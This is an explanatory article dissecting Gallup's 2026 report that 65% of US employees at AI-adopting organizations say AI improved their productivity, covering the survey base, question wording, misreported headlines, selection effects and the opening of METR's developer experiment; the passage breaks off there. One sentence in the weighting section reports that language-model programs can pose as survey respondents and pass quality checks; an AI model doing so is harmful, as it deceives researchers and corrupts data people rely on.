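# Gallup's 65% finding on AI and US workers' productivity

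## Where the 65 percent figure comes from

In 2026 the American polling company Gallup reported that 65% of US employees in organizations that have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) say the technology has improved their productivity. The figure covers only employees in those organizations, who made up 41% of US employees in February 2026. In May a technology news site reported the same 65% as a share of all US workers and added that businesses were lagging behind.

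Gallup has run opinion polls for more than 80 years and also sells advice to employers on managing their staff. Every quarter it surveys adults who work full or part time for US organizations. The respondents belong to the Gallup Panel, a pool of about 100,000 people. Gallup recruits members by dialing random telephone numbers and drawing random addresses. People cannot sign themselves up, which avoids a known weakness of cheap online polls. Members take the workforce survey online, and Gallup weights the answers so that the sample matches the national population in gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Gallup used to ask about AI once a year. It has asked every quarter since the second quarter of 2025, according to the Gallup-affiliated economist Christos Makridis (2026) in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*.

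The 65% is a share of employees who told Gallup that, to the best of their knowledge, their organization had implemented AI tools or technology to improve how it works. This group includes people who rarely or never use those tools. Most of the confusion over the figure comes from reading it as a share of all employees or of AI users. In the February numbers, 41% of US employees were in this group, so the 65% comes to roughly 27% of all US employees.

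### From February to May 2026

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees between February 4 and 19, 2026. The 65 percent figure from that survey reached the public by two routes in April, and those routes help explain what went wrong later.

One publication that includes the 65% figure is Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace 2026* (2026), released on April 8. This annual study of how employees in more than 140 countries feel about their jobs draws almost entirely on the Gallup World Poll, which Gallup conducts mostly face to face or by telephone. According to an editor's note at the head of the AI section, however, the findings there come from separate US surveys. In that section, 65% of US workers in organizations that have implemented AI rated its effect on their own productivity as "somewhat" or "extremely" positive, and another 7% rated it negative. The press release, Gallup's *Global Employee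 Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026), omits the 65% figure and concentrates on disengaged managers.

The figure also appeared the following week in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Andy Kemp's article on Gallup's website about the February survey. Kemp gave the 65% as a share of employees "within organizations implementing AI" and added that it holds regardless of how often they personally use AI. Sixteen percent called the effect on productivity extremely positive, and about 49% called it somewhat positive. But the subheading above Kemp's paragraph credits the gains to "AI users", a different group.

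News stories differed on which workers the 65% describes. In *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press story that Fortune carried on April 14, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) accurately reported that about four in ten workers say their organization has adopted AI, and that about two-thirds of *those* workers report a positive effect. Allwork.Space (2026), a site about the future of work, covered the findings in April and introduced the 65% with the phrase "most employees using AI", which repeats the slip in Gallup's subheading.

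The version that dropped the base altogether appeared on Tech.co on May 20, under the headline "Study: 65% of US Workers Say AI Has Improved Their Productivity". The story repeats the claim and makes it worse. It describes the poll as one of the largest in the world, with 141,444 employed respondents. Gallup interviewed that many employed people worldwide in 2025 for the engagement and wellbeing chapters, but according to the editor's note, the AI findings did not come from those interviews. The story also says workers reported a gain "in the last year", a time limit that appears in neither of Gallup's April accounts. Even the word "workers" is slightly too broad, because readers will naturally include freelancers, and Gallup's survey covers people who work for organizations.

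Tech.co is not solely responsible for the error, because Gallup itself shortens the finding when space is tight. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page where it keeps its running AI statistics, includes the full sentence about organizations that have implemented AI. A few lines below, a "key insight" begins "Two in three employees say AI has improved their productivity". Anyone who copied only that line would end up with something very close to the Tech.co headline.

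Gallup asked the question again in May 2026 and again got 65%. The share calling the effect extremely positive was 17%, compared with 16% in February, a difference too small to treat as a change. (February's margin of sampling error was ±0.9 percentage points for the full sample, and it is wider for the smaller group at adopting organizations.) The repeated result makes it unlikely that the 65% was a fluke of one sample, but repeating the poll cannot show whether employees' belief is correct.

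The spring results include a second 65% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Kemp's article on the second quarter, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 65% of employees who use AI for search or research say it has improved their productivity. The match is a coincidence, because this figure covers only people who use AI for one particular purpose.

### The August 2026 date

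Gallup labels the 65% figure "as of May 2026", both on its tracking page and in *AI and Workplace Productivity*, an explainer for managers. People often date the finding to August 2026, probably because Gallup collected new AI data that month and the tracking page now shows August figures for how many employees use AI and how many say their organization has adopted it. The page has no August measurement of productivity.

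In August, *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Ray, 2026) described a study by Gallup and Bentley University in which most Americans took a negative view of AI in advertisements. In October, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) covered employees who use AI at work, who report gains in speed and creativity and are also more likely to hold good jobs already. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covered employees who use AI a few times a week or more. They say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. The percentages in the October and November articles describe only people who use AI, so they should not be read as a continuation of the series that includes the 65% figure.

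### Two meanings of "businesses lag"

The second half of the popular version, that businesses are lagging behind, can be read in two ways, and the evidence for one reading does not support the other.

The gap can mean that organizations have been slower than their workers to take up AI. Gallup's data partly supported this in the first half of 2026. In February, half of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, while 41% said their organization had adopted it. In the second-quarter article, Kemp reports that organizational adoption had lagged the growth of individual use, then jumped to 47% in a single quarter. By August the two shares were 53% and 49%. This gap has been closing, and its direction depends on what counts as use. Only 32% of employees used AI a few times a week or more in August, so by that stricter test organizations are ahead of their workers. On its tracking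 page, Gallup uses the term "integration-adoption lag" to mean that employers have installed the tools but many employees do not regularly use them.

It can also mean that organizations which already have AI show little for it. Tech.co reads it this way. Its story contrasts the 65% with the 12% of employees who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done in their organization, and calls the poll another example of businesses failing to cash in. Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, made a similar complaint in the April press release, saying that the results of investment in AI "are not showing up in the bottom line". He proposed better managers as the remedy, which Gallup has a commercial interest in promoting, but his observation has independent support. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United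 States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years.

The remedies also differ. An organization that has been slow to adopt AI can catch up within a few quarters by buying tools and letting people use them. If an organization has already adopted AI and sees no result, more adoption may not help.

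### How a worker's gain can fail to become a firm's gain

Gallup's 65% and the nine in ten from the executives' survey can both be true, because the two surveys measure different things.

Gallup's figure is a *self-report*, meaning a person's own estimate of an effect. Nobody timed the respondents or counted what they produced. To answer accurately, employees would have to know how productive they would have been in the same months without AI, which they can only estimate. Self-reports also vary with who is asked and what the question is. Jared Northup, a research analyst at the payroll company ADP, found in the company's 2025 survey of workers around the world that those who use AI do not report feeling more productive. ADP surveyed workers in many countries and Gallup in only one, so ADP's result does not refute the 65%, but it is a reason not to treat either survey as a measurement of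 productivity.

*Labor productivity*, the measure economists and executives care about, is output per hour worked across a whole firm or economy, though some surveys of firms use sales per employee instead. The 65% is the share of people who perceive some improvement, and most of them chose the milder of the two positive answers. It doesn't measure how large the improvement was, so it could be the same whether each of them had become 1% or 30% more productive.

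Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends four of them drafting reports. If AI halves the drafting time, the employee saves two hours a week, or 5% of the total, and can truthfully tell Gallup that AI has made a difference. The firm's output rises if the employee spends those two hours serving more customers, but not if they go into correcting the AI's drafts or into a less hurried afternoon. The manager who approves the reports may already have been the bottleneck, in which case finished drafts wait longer for approval and clients receive nothing sooner. And if the firm measures productivity in sales, better or faster reports count only once somebody pays for them.

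Averaging shrinks the effect further. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey from the summer of 2026, found that the 9% of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. A firm may employ few such people, and many of its other employees could still honestly report a benefit, but the total benefit would hardly affect the firm's accounts.

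Gallup's own explanation concerns how work is organized. Kemp's April article places the benefits at the level of individual tasks, such as drafting, summarizing and generating ideas, and suggests that many organizations have not yet redesigned their workflows and roles around AI. Makridis formalizes this idea in a simple economic model. In it, a worker's return from using AI on a task depends on two things that management controls: how far the firm has embedded the technology, through training, redesigned workflows and links to existing systems, and how clearly managers explain what it is for. Each makes the other more valuable, because training helps more when workers know which uses the firm wants, and clear guidance helps more when the tools fit the work. The model implies that a firm that only buys licenses should expect little benefit.

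Makridis connects this with the productivity J-curve. A technology with many uses often requires spending on new processes before any improvement becomes visible, so measured productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises. The J-curve fits the pattern in the polls, but Makridis's evidence comes from employees' answers about AI use, engagement, burnout and perceived productivity, not from firms' output. The gap between workers' reported gains and flat firm-level results could therefore mean that the gains are real but firms are slow to turn them into output, or that workers overestimate what AI does for them.

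## Who the 65 percent are and what they were asked

The size of the puzzle depends on how much workers claimed, whether they overestimate AI or their firms fail to make use of it. They claimed less than the headlines suggest. Gallup asked employees on a five-point scale whether AI was good or bad for their own productivity, and counted the top two answers as an improvement.

### The question and its answers

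Makridis, who works with data from the same Gallup panel, gives one version of the wording, in which Gallup asked employees what type of impact they thought AI tools "will have on your individual productivity and efficiency at work". They answered on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive).

The future tense matters because an employee can expect a benefit without having had one. An earlier Gallup article on workplace training also used it, reporting that employees who had taken required AI training were 89% more likely than untrained ones to say AI *will* have an extremely positive impact on their productivity. In 2026, however, Gallup's tracking page, its global report and Kemp's April article all describe an effect that AI has already had. Gallup most likely reworded the question once enough employees had AI to judge, though these sources paraphrase the question instead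 of quoting it. Some doubt remains because Makridis's paper, which runs to the first quarter of 2026, gives only the "will have" version. If Gallup still used that version in February, the 65% would be the share of employees who expected a benefit.

The word "AI" also covers more than many readers will assume. According to Makridis, before asking employees how often they use AI, Gallup defines it as a computer doing, or improving, something people usually do. A delivery firm's route planner fits that definition as well as a chatbot does, so the 65% figure isn't only about tools like ChatGPT.

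The 65% in February combines 16% who rated AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive and about 49% who rated it somewhat positive. Another 7% gave a negative rating, according to Gallup's global report, and the remaining 28% reported no effect either way or gave no rating. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by nine to one, but three in four of the positive answers were only "somewhat positive". The May split was nearly identical, at 17% extremely positive and about 48% somewhat positive.

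The scale has no unit such as hours or percent, so a programmer who saves an hour a day and a receptionist who saves ten minutes a week could both reasonably pick "somewhat positive". The question also combines productivity and efficiency, though one can rise without the other. A clerk who finishes the usual invoices by three o'clock instead of five is more efficient, but produces no more that day unless they do other work in the last two hours.

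Another wording problem is in the question that determines which employees the percentage covers. Gallup asks employees whether their organization has implemented AI to improve its practices, and Kemp's second-quarter article lists the improvements as "productivity, efficiency or quality". Everyone covered has therefore said, in the same questionnaire, that their employer brought in AI to improve things, which may nudge some of them toward saying that it worked. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect, and it could be trivial.

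### Employees who rarely or never use AI

Kemp said that the 65% holds regardless of personal use, and the share of the base who are not regular users can be estimated from figures in Gallup's explainer for managers. In AI-adopting organizations, 36% of employees strongly agree that their manager supports the use of AI, and 78% of those employees are frequent users, meaning that they use AI at work a few times a week or more. Among the other 64% of employees, 44% are frequent users. The weighted average is 0.36 × 78% + 0.64 × 44%, or about 56%. Roughly 44% of the base therefore uses AI less often than a few times a week, and some of those people never use it.

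It may seem odd that someone who never uses AI could credit it with an improvement, but AI can change a person's work without passing through that person's hands. A nurse may get a better rota from scheduling software, or a salesperson may receive cleaner notes from a colleague who used a chatbot. Other non-users may simply be expressing a good opinion of the technology. Makridis's data confirm that Gallup has put the question, at least in its "will have" form, to people who use AI once a year or less. Frequent users rated the impact 1.1 standard deviations higher than that group did. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers are spread, and a gap of more than one is large.)

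Gallup itself has mixed up these groups. Its *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) says 17% of employees who use AI at least weekly in AI-adopting organizations give it the top rating, but a few lines later it puts that share at 24% for weekly users and 5% for those who use AI less. Weighting the 24% and 5% by the proportions worked out above gives 0.56 × 24% + 0.44 × 5%, or about 16%. That is close to the 17% that Gallup's tracking page reports for *all* employees in AI-adopting organizations, so the 17% almost certainly describes that whole group, and the figure for weekly users is 24%.

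The base also excludes the employees, about one in five, who told Gallup they did not know whether their organization had adopted AI. Some of them surely work for employers that have adopted it. People who have not noticed any AI at work are unlikely to credit it with much, so leaving them out probably pushes the 65% up. Gallup's figures do not show how large this selection effect is.

### From 65 percent to a share of all employees

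The 65% covers only employees who said their organization had adopted AI. In February, that was 41 of every 100 US employees, so about 27 of every 100 reported a positive effect (0.65 × 41). In May, the group had grown to 47 of every 100, and 65% of 47 is about 31. The same multiplication converts the percentage for each answer into a share of all US employees.

| Out of every 100 US employees | February 2026 | May 2026 |
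|---|---|---|
| Employer has adopted AI, effect extremely positive | 7 | 8 |
| Employer has adopted AI, effect somewhat positive | 20 | 23 |
| Employer has adopted AI, no positive effect reported | 14 | 16 |
| Employer has not adopted AI, or employee is unsure | 59 | 53 |

In its engagement article, Gallup equates one percentage point of the US workforce with about 1.6 million employees. At that rate, the February result represents about 43 million people and the May result about 49 million. The popular version of the finding, 65% of all US workers, would represent about 104 million.

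### AI users at other employers

The 27% and the 31% are minimums, because they leave out people who use AI outside AI-adopting organizations. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for elderly patients, according to a news story on the February poll (Carrier Management, 2026). If Segal were in Gallup's sample, his opinion of AI would count toward the 65% only if he also said that his employer had adopted it. After its survey in the third quarter of 2025, Gallup concluded that some employees were using personal AI tools, or using AI without knowing their organization's strategy.

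Subtraction gives the minimum size of this group. In February, 50 of every 100 employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, but only 41 worked for an organization they knew had adopted it. Even if all 41 used AI, the other nine users didn't work for such an organization. The same calculation for May, 52 minus 47, gives five. The real numbers are higher because many people in organizations that have adopted AI don't use it.

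Gallup appears to have asked these outside users about their productivity as well. According to Carrier Management, about seven in ten leaders who use AI said in February that it had made them more efficient, compared with just over half of individual contributors (employees responsible only for their own work). Individual contributors are the majority of the workforce, so if these results came only from users in AI-adopting organizations, the average for those users would fall below 65%. Non-users in those organizations would then have to be more positive than users to bring the overall figure up to 65%, which is hard to believe. The figures make better sense if Gallup also asked AI users at other employers, and if those users were less positive. Gallup's articles break down users' answers by role and task but don't give a total, so the exact national share has to be estimated.

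In May, frequent users in AI-adopting organizations made up about 26 of every 100 employees (56% of 47). That leaves at most 26 of the 52 AI users who could have worked elsewhere, and at least five did. If about half of these outside users would report a gain, they add between 3 and 13 to the 31 already counted, so roughly 33% to 44% of US employees believed AI had made them more productive. Even if every outside user reported a gain, the total would reach only about 57%, so Gallup's data cannot support a figure of 65% for all US workers. The other 43 in every 100 would be the 16 who reported no gain at organizations with AI and about 27 who neither use AI nor know of any at their workplace.

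### The panel, the weighting and the margin of error

Gallup drew its February sample of 23,717 employees from a panel that it recruits at random. A pollster needs random recruitment to justify a margin of error, because the calculation assumes that chance decided who was invited. Makridis adds a newer argument for closed panels, citing 2025 work by S. J. Westwood: programs built on language models can pose as survey respondents and pass the standard quality checks at very high rates. Such a program can easily sign up for an open online survey, but it can't volunteer for a panel that Gallup recruits by drawing addresses at random.

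Not everyone Gallup invites takes part, however, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If graduates make up 50% of respondents but only 40% of the population, for example, the pollster counts each graduate's answer as 0.8 of a response and everyone else's as 1.2. Gallup does this for several traits at once, with targets from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster measures and has a target for. People willing to fill in web surveys every few months may be more comfortable with computers, and so with AI, than other people of the same age and education. If so, weighting by age and education would not correct for that difference.

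Carrier Management and Tech.co both give the wrong sample size. Carrier Management's figure of 3,717 employees is evidently a misprint of 23,717. The same story gives a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points, but the margin for 3,717 people would be at least about ±1.6. Tech.co's figure of 141,444 is Gallup's worldwide count of employed respondents, more than fourteen times the number of people behind the 65%.

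That number is about 9,700, or 41% of 23,717. When a proportion *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is just under one percentage point for *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 9,700.

Weighting makes the true margin somewhat wider, because counting some people's answers more than others' has the same effect as using a smaller sample. For the full 23,717 respondents, the simple formula gives at most ±0.64 points, while Gallup publishes ±0.9, about 1.4 times as much. Applying the same factor to the smaller group of 9,700 gives roughly ±1.3 points. The margin could be wider still, since Makridis notes that Gallup asks only part of the sample some of its workplace questions. If half of the 9,700 had answered the productivity question, the margin would be about ±1.9 points.

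Even with the widest of these margins, the result stays between 63% and 67%. It changes much more depending on which employees and which answers are counted. Reading the 65% as a share of all employees overstates the share Gallup can document, 27%, by 38 points, nearly thirty times the likely margin. Counting only the "extremely positive" answers lowers the result by 49 points. The margin of error also doesn't account for employees who misjudge their own productivity, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

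### A flat 65 percent in a growing group

Between February and May, the share of employees in AI-adopting organizations rose by six points, while the share of those employees reporting a gain stayed at 65%. The number of people reporting a gain therefore grew by about four in every 100 employees, or about 6 million people.

It is less clear how views changed within the group. If the employees who were already in it in February held the same views in May, then about 65% of the newcomers must also have been positive. That would be mildly surprising, because people whose employers had only just brought in AI would probably still be learning to use it. Alternatively, longer-standing users could have grown more positive as the tools improved, offsetting less positive views among newcomers. The published figures are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities. Gallup rounds to whole percentages,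 which alone allows the newcomers' share to be anywhere between about 58% and 72%, and sampling error widens that range further.

Gallup could settle the matter by following individuals, because many of the same people answer its surveys repeatedly. In Makridis's data from 2023 to early 2026, 63% of workers appear in at least two rounds. The overlap also means that May's matching result is weaker confirmation of February's than a completely fresh sample would have given, since Gallup was to some extent asking the same people the same question.

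The benefit itself may have changed even though the figure stayed flat. According to Gallup's tracking page, the share of employees in AI-adopting organizations who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done there rose from 12% in the April report to 14% in May, so opinion may have shifted slightly. The productivity question would miss most changes of that kind. An employee who chose "somewhat positive" in February and was getting twice as much out of AI by May could truthfully choose the same answer again.

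## Which workers and which uses report gains

The steady 65% combines employees whose experiences of AI differ widely. Leaders and people who use AI for coding or for many purposes report the strongest gains, while service workers and office staff report weaker ones. Most of these breakdowns cover only employees who use AI, whereas the 65% covers everyone at organizations that have adopted it. The breakdowns show who is pleased with AI, but it is much harder to tell from them whether AI caused the reported gains.

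### Gains by type of use

For May 2026, Kemp published ratings of six uses, along with the share of AI users who use AI in each way.

| Use | Share of AI users who use AI this way | Share of those people who report a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |
| Slides | 17% | 76% |
| Data analysis | 18% | 75% |
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |

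The two most common uses have the lowest ratings. One plausible reason is that technical work gives quicker feedback. A programmer can run generated code and see at once whether it works, while someone who drafts a report with AI may never learn whether the draft was better than their own would have been.

However, some of the 12-point gap between coding and search probably comes from who uses AI to code. Among frequent users, 22% use AI for coding, compared with 8% of infrequent users. In May, 52 of every 100 employees used AI, 30 of them frequently. Frequent users were therefore 58% of all AI users but about four in five of those who code with AI. They also tend to rate AI more highly, so any use that attracts them will be rated well.

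Searching and writing rank low in the table, but they are the activities on which frequent users in Kemp's November article report spending less time. A low rank therefore does not mean that a use saves little time.

### Gains by number of uses

Reported productivity gains vary much more with the number of uses than with the type. Among people who use AI for one or two purposes, 45% report a gain. The share rises to 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six, and 90% for seven or more.

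The 45% is lower than every rating in the table because people with many uses weigh more heavily there. Someone who uses AI for seven purposes can count toward several rows, while someone with a single use counts toward only one. Suppose that 50 employees use AI only for search and another 50 use it for seven purposes, including search and coding. If 45% of the first group and 90% of the second report a gain, search gets a rating of about 68% and coding gets 90%. Coding's rating is much higher in this example even if using AI for coding adds nothing to anyone's productivity.

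The rise from 45% to 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because a person with more uses has more chances to find one that helps. If each use had a one-in-three chance of making someone more productive, independently of the others, and people reported a gain whenever at least one use helped, the shares for the four groups would be about 44%, 75%, 89% and at least 94%. Gallup's figures start at about the same point and rise more slowly, so they are no evidence that the uses reinforce one another. People with seven uses report a gain more often than people with two, but the figures don't show whether they gain more.

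### Leaders, clerks and service workers

In February, 21% of leaders who use AI called its effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. By occupation, Kemp found the best ratings among health care workers and people in technical and professional jobs. Service workers and office administrative staff were more likely to say that AI had little effect, no effect or a negative one.

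Kemp attributes the leaders' advantage to more exposure to AI and to work that suits it, such as analysis, planning and communication. The weak result for office staff is more surprising, since clerical work involves many letters, forms and schedules. But office and administrative workers use AI less than some other desk workers. In early 2026, according to Makridis, the share who used it frequently was in the low twenties, about half the 44% in business and finance.

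Frequency of use could account for roughly half of the gap between leaders and individual contributors. In *AI in the Workplace*, a companion article on the February survey, Kemp reports that 67% of leaders at organizations with AI tools use them frequently, compared with 46% of individual contributors. At AI-adopting organizations, 24% of weekly users give AI the top rating, compared with 5% of people who use it less. If only frequency mattered, about 18% of leaders and 14% of individual contributors would give the top rating, a gap of four points instead of eight. This estimate is rough because the 5% figure covers a group that includes some people who never use AI. The other half of the gap could come from the kind of work leaders do or from their attitude to AI. Leaders often help choose the tools, which gives them a reason to view AI favorably.

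Gallup says in its explainer for managers that leaders are pulling further ahead in both use and perceived benefit. For use, that depends on how the gap is measured. Between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, frequent use rose from 17% to 51% among leaders and from 9% to 26% among individual contributors. The gap in percentage points tripled, but use also roughly tripled in each group, so leaders remained about twice as likely to use AI frequently.

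### Gallup's claim about managers

On its tracking page, Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver of widespread adoption". In February, at organizations that had adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports AI used it frequently, compared with 44% of other employees.

"Driver" implies causation, and "strongest" rests on a one-point lead. Kemp's companion article gives three similar comparisons. Among employees who strongly agree that AI fits well with their existing systems, 88% are frequent users, compared with 55% of the others. The figures are 72% and 44% for employers that support experimenting with AI, and 68% and 47% for employers with clear AI policies. The gap is 34 points for manager support and 33 for fit with existing systems. The same employers probably do several of these things at once, and these simple comparisons cannot isolate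 the manager's contribution. The explainer more carefully describes manager support as one of two conditions "most strongly associated" with frequent use.

The 78% and 44% also measure how often people use AI, not whether it makes them more productive. Gallup reports benefits as ratios. In May, employees with strong manager support were 8.7 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI had transformed work at their organization. Since 36% of employees reported such support and 14% of the whole group strongly agreed, the ratio implies that only about 32% of employees with strong support strongly agreed, compared with about 4% of the others.

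Gallup sells management advice and runs a paid training program for managers, and the explainer ends by inviting leaders to contact the company for help. That commercial interest is a reason to be wary when the explainer presents an association as a cause, though not to doubt the percentages, which come from a well-designed survey.

### Reverse causation

Kemp is more cautious about the number of uses, warning in the second-quarter article that the pattern does not prove that adding more uses would bring greater benefits. Kemp explains that employees who already see value in AI may look for more ways to use it, and that some jobs and organizations offer more opportunities than others. Yet Kemp ends the article by suggesting that employers may get more out of AI if they support a wider range of uses. That advice works only if the extra uses cause at least some of the gains.

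Kemp's first alternative is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes before the supposed cause. Two accountants might both try AI on invoices. One succeeds and then tries it on emails, slides and spreadsheets. The other gets wrong totals and doesn't try it on anything else. A survey six months later would find that the accountant with four uses reports a gain and the accountant with one use does not, but the success with invoices led to the extra uses.

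Workers in Gallup's panel change how much they use AI often enough to affect who counts as a frequent user. Makridis compared the same workers' answers in successive survey rounds. Among occasional users, 28% had become frequent users by the next round, and about 18% had dropped to using AI once a year or less. About 23% of frequent users had cut back. If people cut back mostly because AI disappointed them, the remaining frequent users will be unusually satisfied, even if the average benefit to everyone who tried AI was small.

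Makridis also used the panel to test how much of the link between use and perceived productivity comes from differences between people. The test used person fixed effects, which compare each person only with themselves in other rounds and so remove the influence of constant traits, such as a lasting enthusiasm for technology. Frequent users rated their productivity 1.11 standard deviations higher than people who barely use AI. If frequent use produced that whole gap, a person's rating should rise by about that much when they become a frequent user. The estimated rise was only 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.39 when Makridis also allowed for changes over time within each group of occupations. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the original gap disappeared, which Makridis calls "consistent with selection into frequent use".

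This is the most direct evidence available on whether AI use causes Gallup's patterns, and it suggests that they mostly reflect who chooses to use AI. It probably overstates the role of that choice somewhat, because comparing people with themselves relies on small changes in their answers, and random noise in those answers can make a real effect look smaller. But part of the remaining 0.18 to 0.39 could still be reverse causation, since people may start to use AI more often in the same months that they discover it helps them.

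The claim about managers has the same problem. A manager may begin to support AI after seeing the team use it well, and employees who use AI every day have more chances to notice what their manager thinks of it.

### Differences between jobs

AI can help with some jobs much more than others. Makridis found that in early 2026, 57% of people in computing and mathematical occupations used AI frequently, compared with less than 15% in transport and in personal care. Programmers have many tasks that AI can help with, so they will tend to use it for more things, use it more often and gain more from it. This doesn't imply that a bus driver would become more productive by finding more uses for AI. Many non-users give a similar reason for avoiding it. In Kemp's companion article, 39% of non-users at organizations with AI tools say they do not believe AI can assist with their work, compared with 22%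 of infrequent users.

Managers' support for AI may also depend on the kind of work. The head of a software team has more reason to encourage AI use than the head of a cleaning crew, whose workers have very few uses for it. Some of the difference between 78% and 44% could therefore come from the kinds of work people do.

Job type cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked the use of generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) to detailed occupations and tasks in a national survey. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. People who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI, so a comparison within a single occupation would still reflect both the tool's effect and differences between the workers who adopt it and those who don't.

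### The American Job Quality Study

People who use AI also tend to have better jobs in ways that have little to do with technology. The evidence comes from *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), which Gallup runs with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, the Families and Workers Fund and the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research. For the second edition, Gallup surveyed 17,874 employed adults aged 18 to 75 between January 26 and March 24, 2026, as Peck reported in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (2026). The edition's findings on AI came out in October. Unlike Gallup's quarterly workforce survey, the study includes many freelancers and contractors.

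The study defines a quality job by minimum standards in five areas: pay and benefits, safety and respect at work, chances to learn and advance, a say in decisions, and a manageable and predictable schedule. By this definition, 41% of workers hold quality jobs, the same share as in 2025. The share is 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never use it.

The 20-point gap fits better with the idea that people in good jobs are more likely to try AI at all than with the idea that AI improves their jobs. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the study use AI at least weekly and 54% have not used it at work, which leaves 18% who use it less than weekly. For the overall share of employees in quality jobs to be 41%, about 51% of this middle group must hold such jobs, or between 45% and 57% allowing for rounding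 in all the published figures. The central estimate is almost the same as the share for weekly users, who should be clearly ahead if AI were making jobs better. This estimate assumes that all the published percentages describe the same set of workers.

The definition of a quality job also partly overlaps with AI use. Having a say in decisions includes influence over how an employer introduces technology, and an AI course could count as a chance to learn. An employer that introduces AI well could therefore raise its workers' job quality scores directly. A stronger test would check whether people who started using AI between the two surveys already had quality jobs in 2025. The study has the data for this, since more than 11,000 people took part in both years. The Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS* says a third round will follow in 2027.

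Quality jobs can affect workers' answers about productivity in two ways. A worker who controls their schedule can choose when to use AI and what to do with the time it frees, so the same tool may actually help them more. But people in quality jobs also give more favorable answers about things AI could hardly have changed. According to Peck, 51% of them report better health, compared with 35% of people in other jobs.

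### Satisfied employees

People who are happy at work may rate everything about their job more highly, including the software, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. Gallup's data show that this could be happening here. The trade publication HR Dive reported that 48% of employees whose managers actively support AI are engaged, Gallup's term for being involved in and enthusiastic about one's work, compared with 30% of other employees. Employees who admire their manager might strongly agree that the manager supports AI, and also credit AI with a benefit, mainly because they feel good about their job.

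Respondents' mood could distort Gallup's largest ratios the most. Employees with strong manager support were 7.4 times as likely in May to strongly agree that, thanks to AI, they more often get to do the work they are best at. That statement closely resembles one of the twelve that Gallup uses to measure engagement, "I have the opportunity to do what I do best every day". Both measures also depend on who picks "strongly agree", and some people favor the end of any scale. The comparison between 78% and 44% is more reliable because it is based on how many times a week people say they use AI, which mood is less likely to affect.

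Trust in an organization's leaders also appears either to raise workers' ratings of AI or to make AI more useful. Makridis followed the same people over time and found that frequent use went with a larger perceived productivity gain when trust was higher. Each standard deviation of trust added between 0.61 and 0.72 standard deviations to the gain. Makridis attributes this to people feeling safe enough to experiment, make mistakes and learn when they trust their leaders. A general good mood alone would not produce this result, because it should also raise the ratings of people who hardly use AI. But a good mood could easily affect how people judge a tool they use every day and know their leaders favor.

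The halo effect, in which contented workers rate everything higher, doesn't explain all the results of ADP's 2025 survey of workers around the world. *AI powers into the workplace*, by Hayes and Northup, reports that 30% of daily AI users were fully engaged, compared with 14% of people who never use AI. Daily users were also less likely to feel overloaded by stress. A halo effect should have made them more positive about their productivity too, but they were four times as likely as non-users to say that they were less productive than they could be. Hayes and Northup suggest that people who hand work to AI may feel they have accomplished less themselves, even if their output has risen. ADP asked about falling short of one's potential and Gallup asked about the effect of AI, so an employee could consistently say yes to both.

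## Whether people can judge their own speed with AI

Gallup and ADP recorded what workers said about AI but could not check it. Checking would mean timing people's work with and without AI, then asking the same people what difference it had made. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, knows of only one study that has done this with people's real work: its own, run in early 2025. The programmers in the study believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. That is a good reason to treat self-reports like Gallup's 65% with caution. However, the AI tools in that study are long out of date, and METR's later evidence points to real gains.

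### The early-2025 experiment

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 16 open-source developers who were experts on the code they worked on. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

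Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided, nearly always by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens and logged the time each task took, including any corrections after a colleague reviewed the code.

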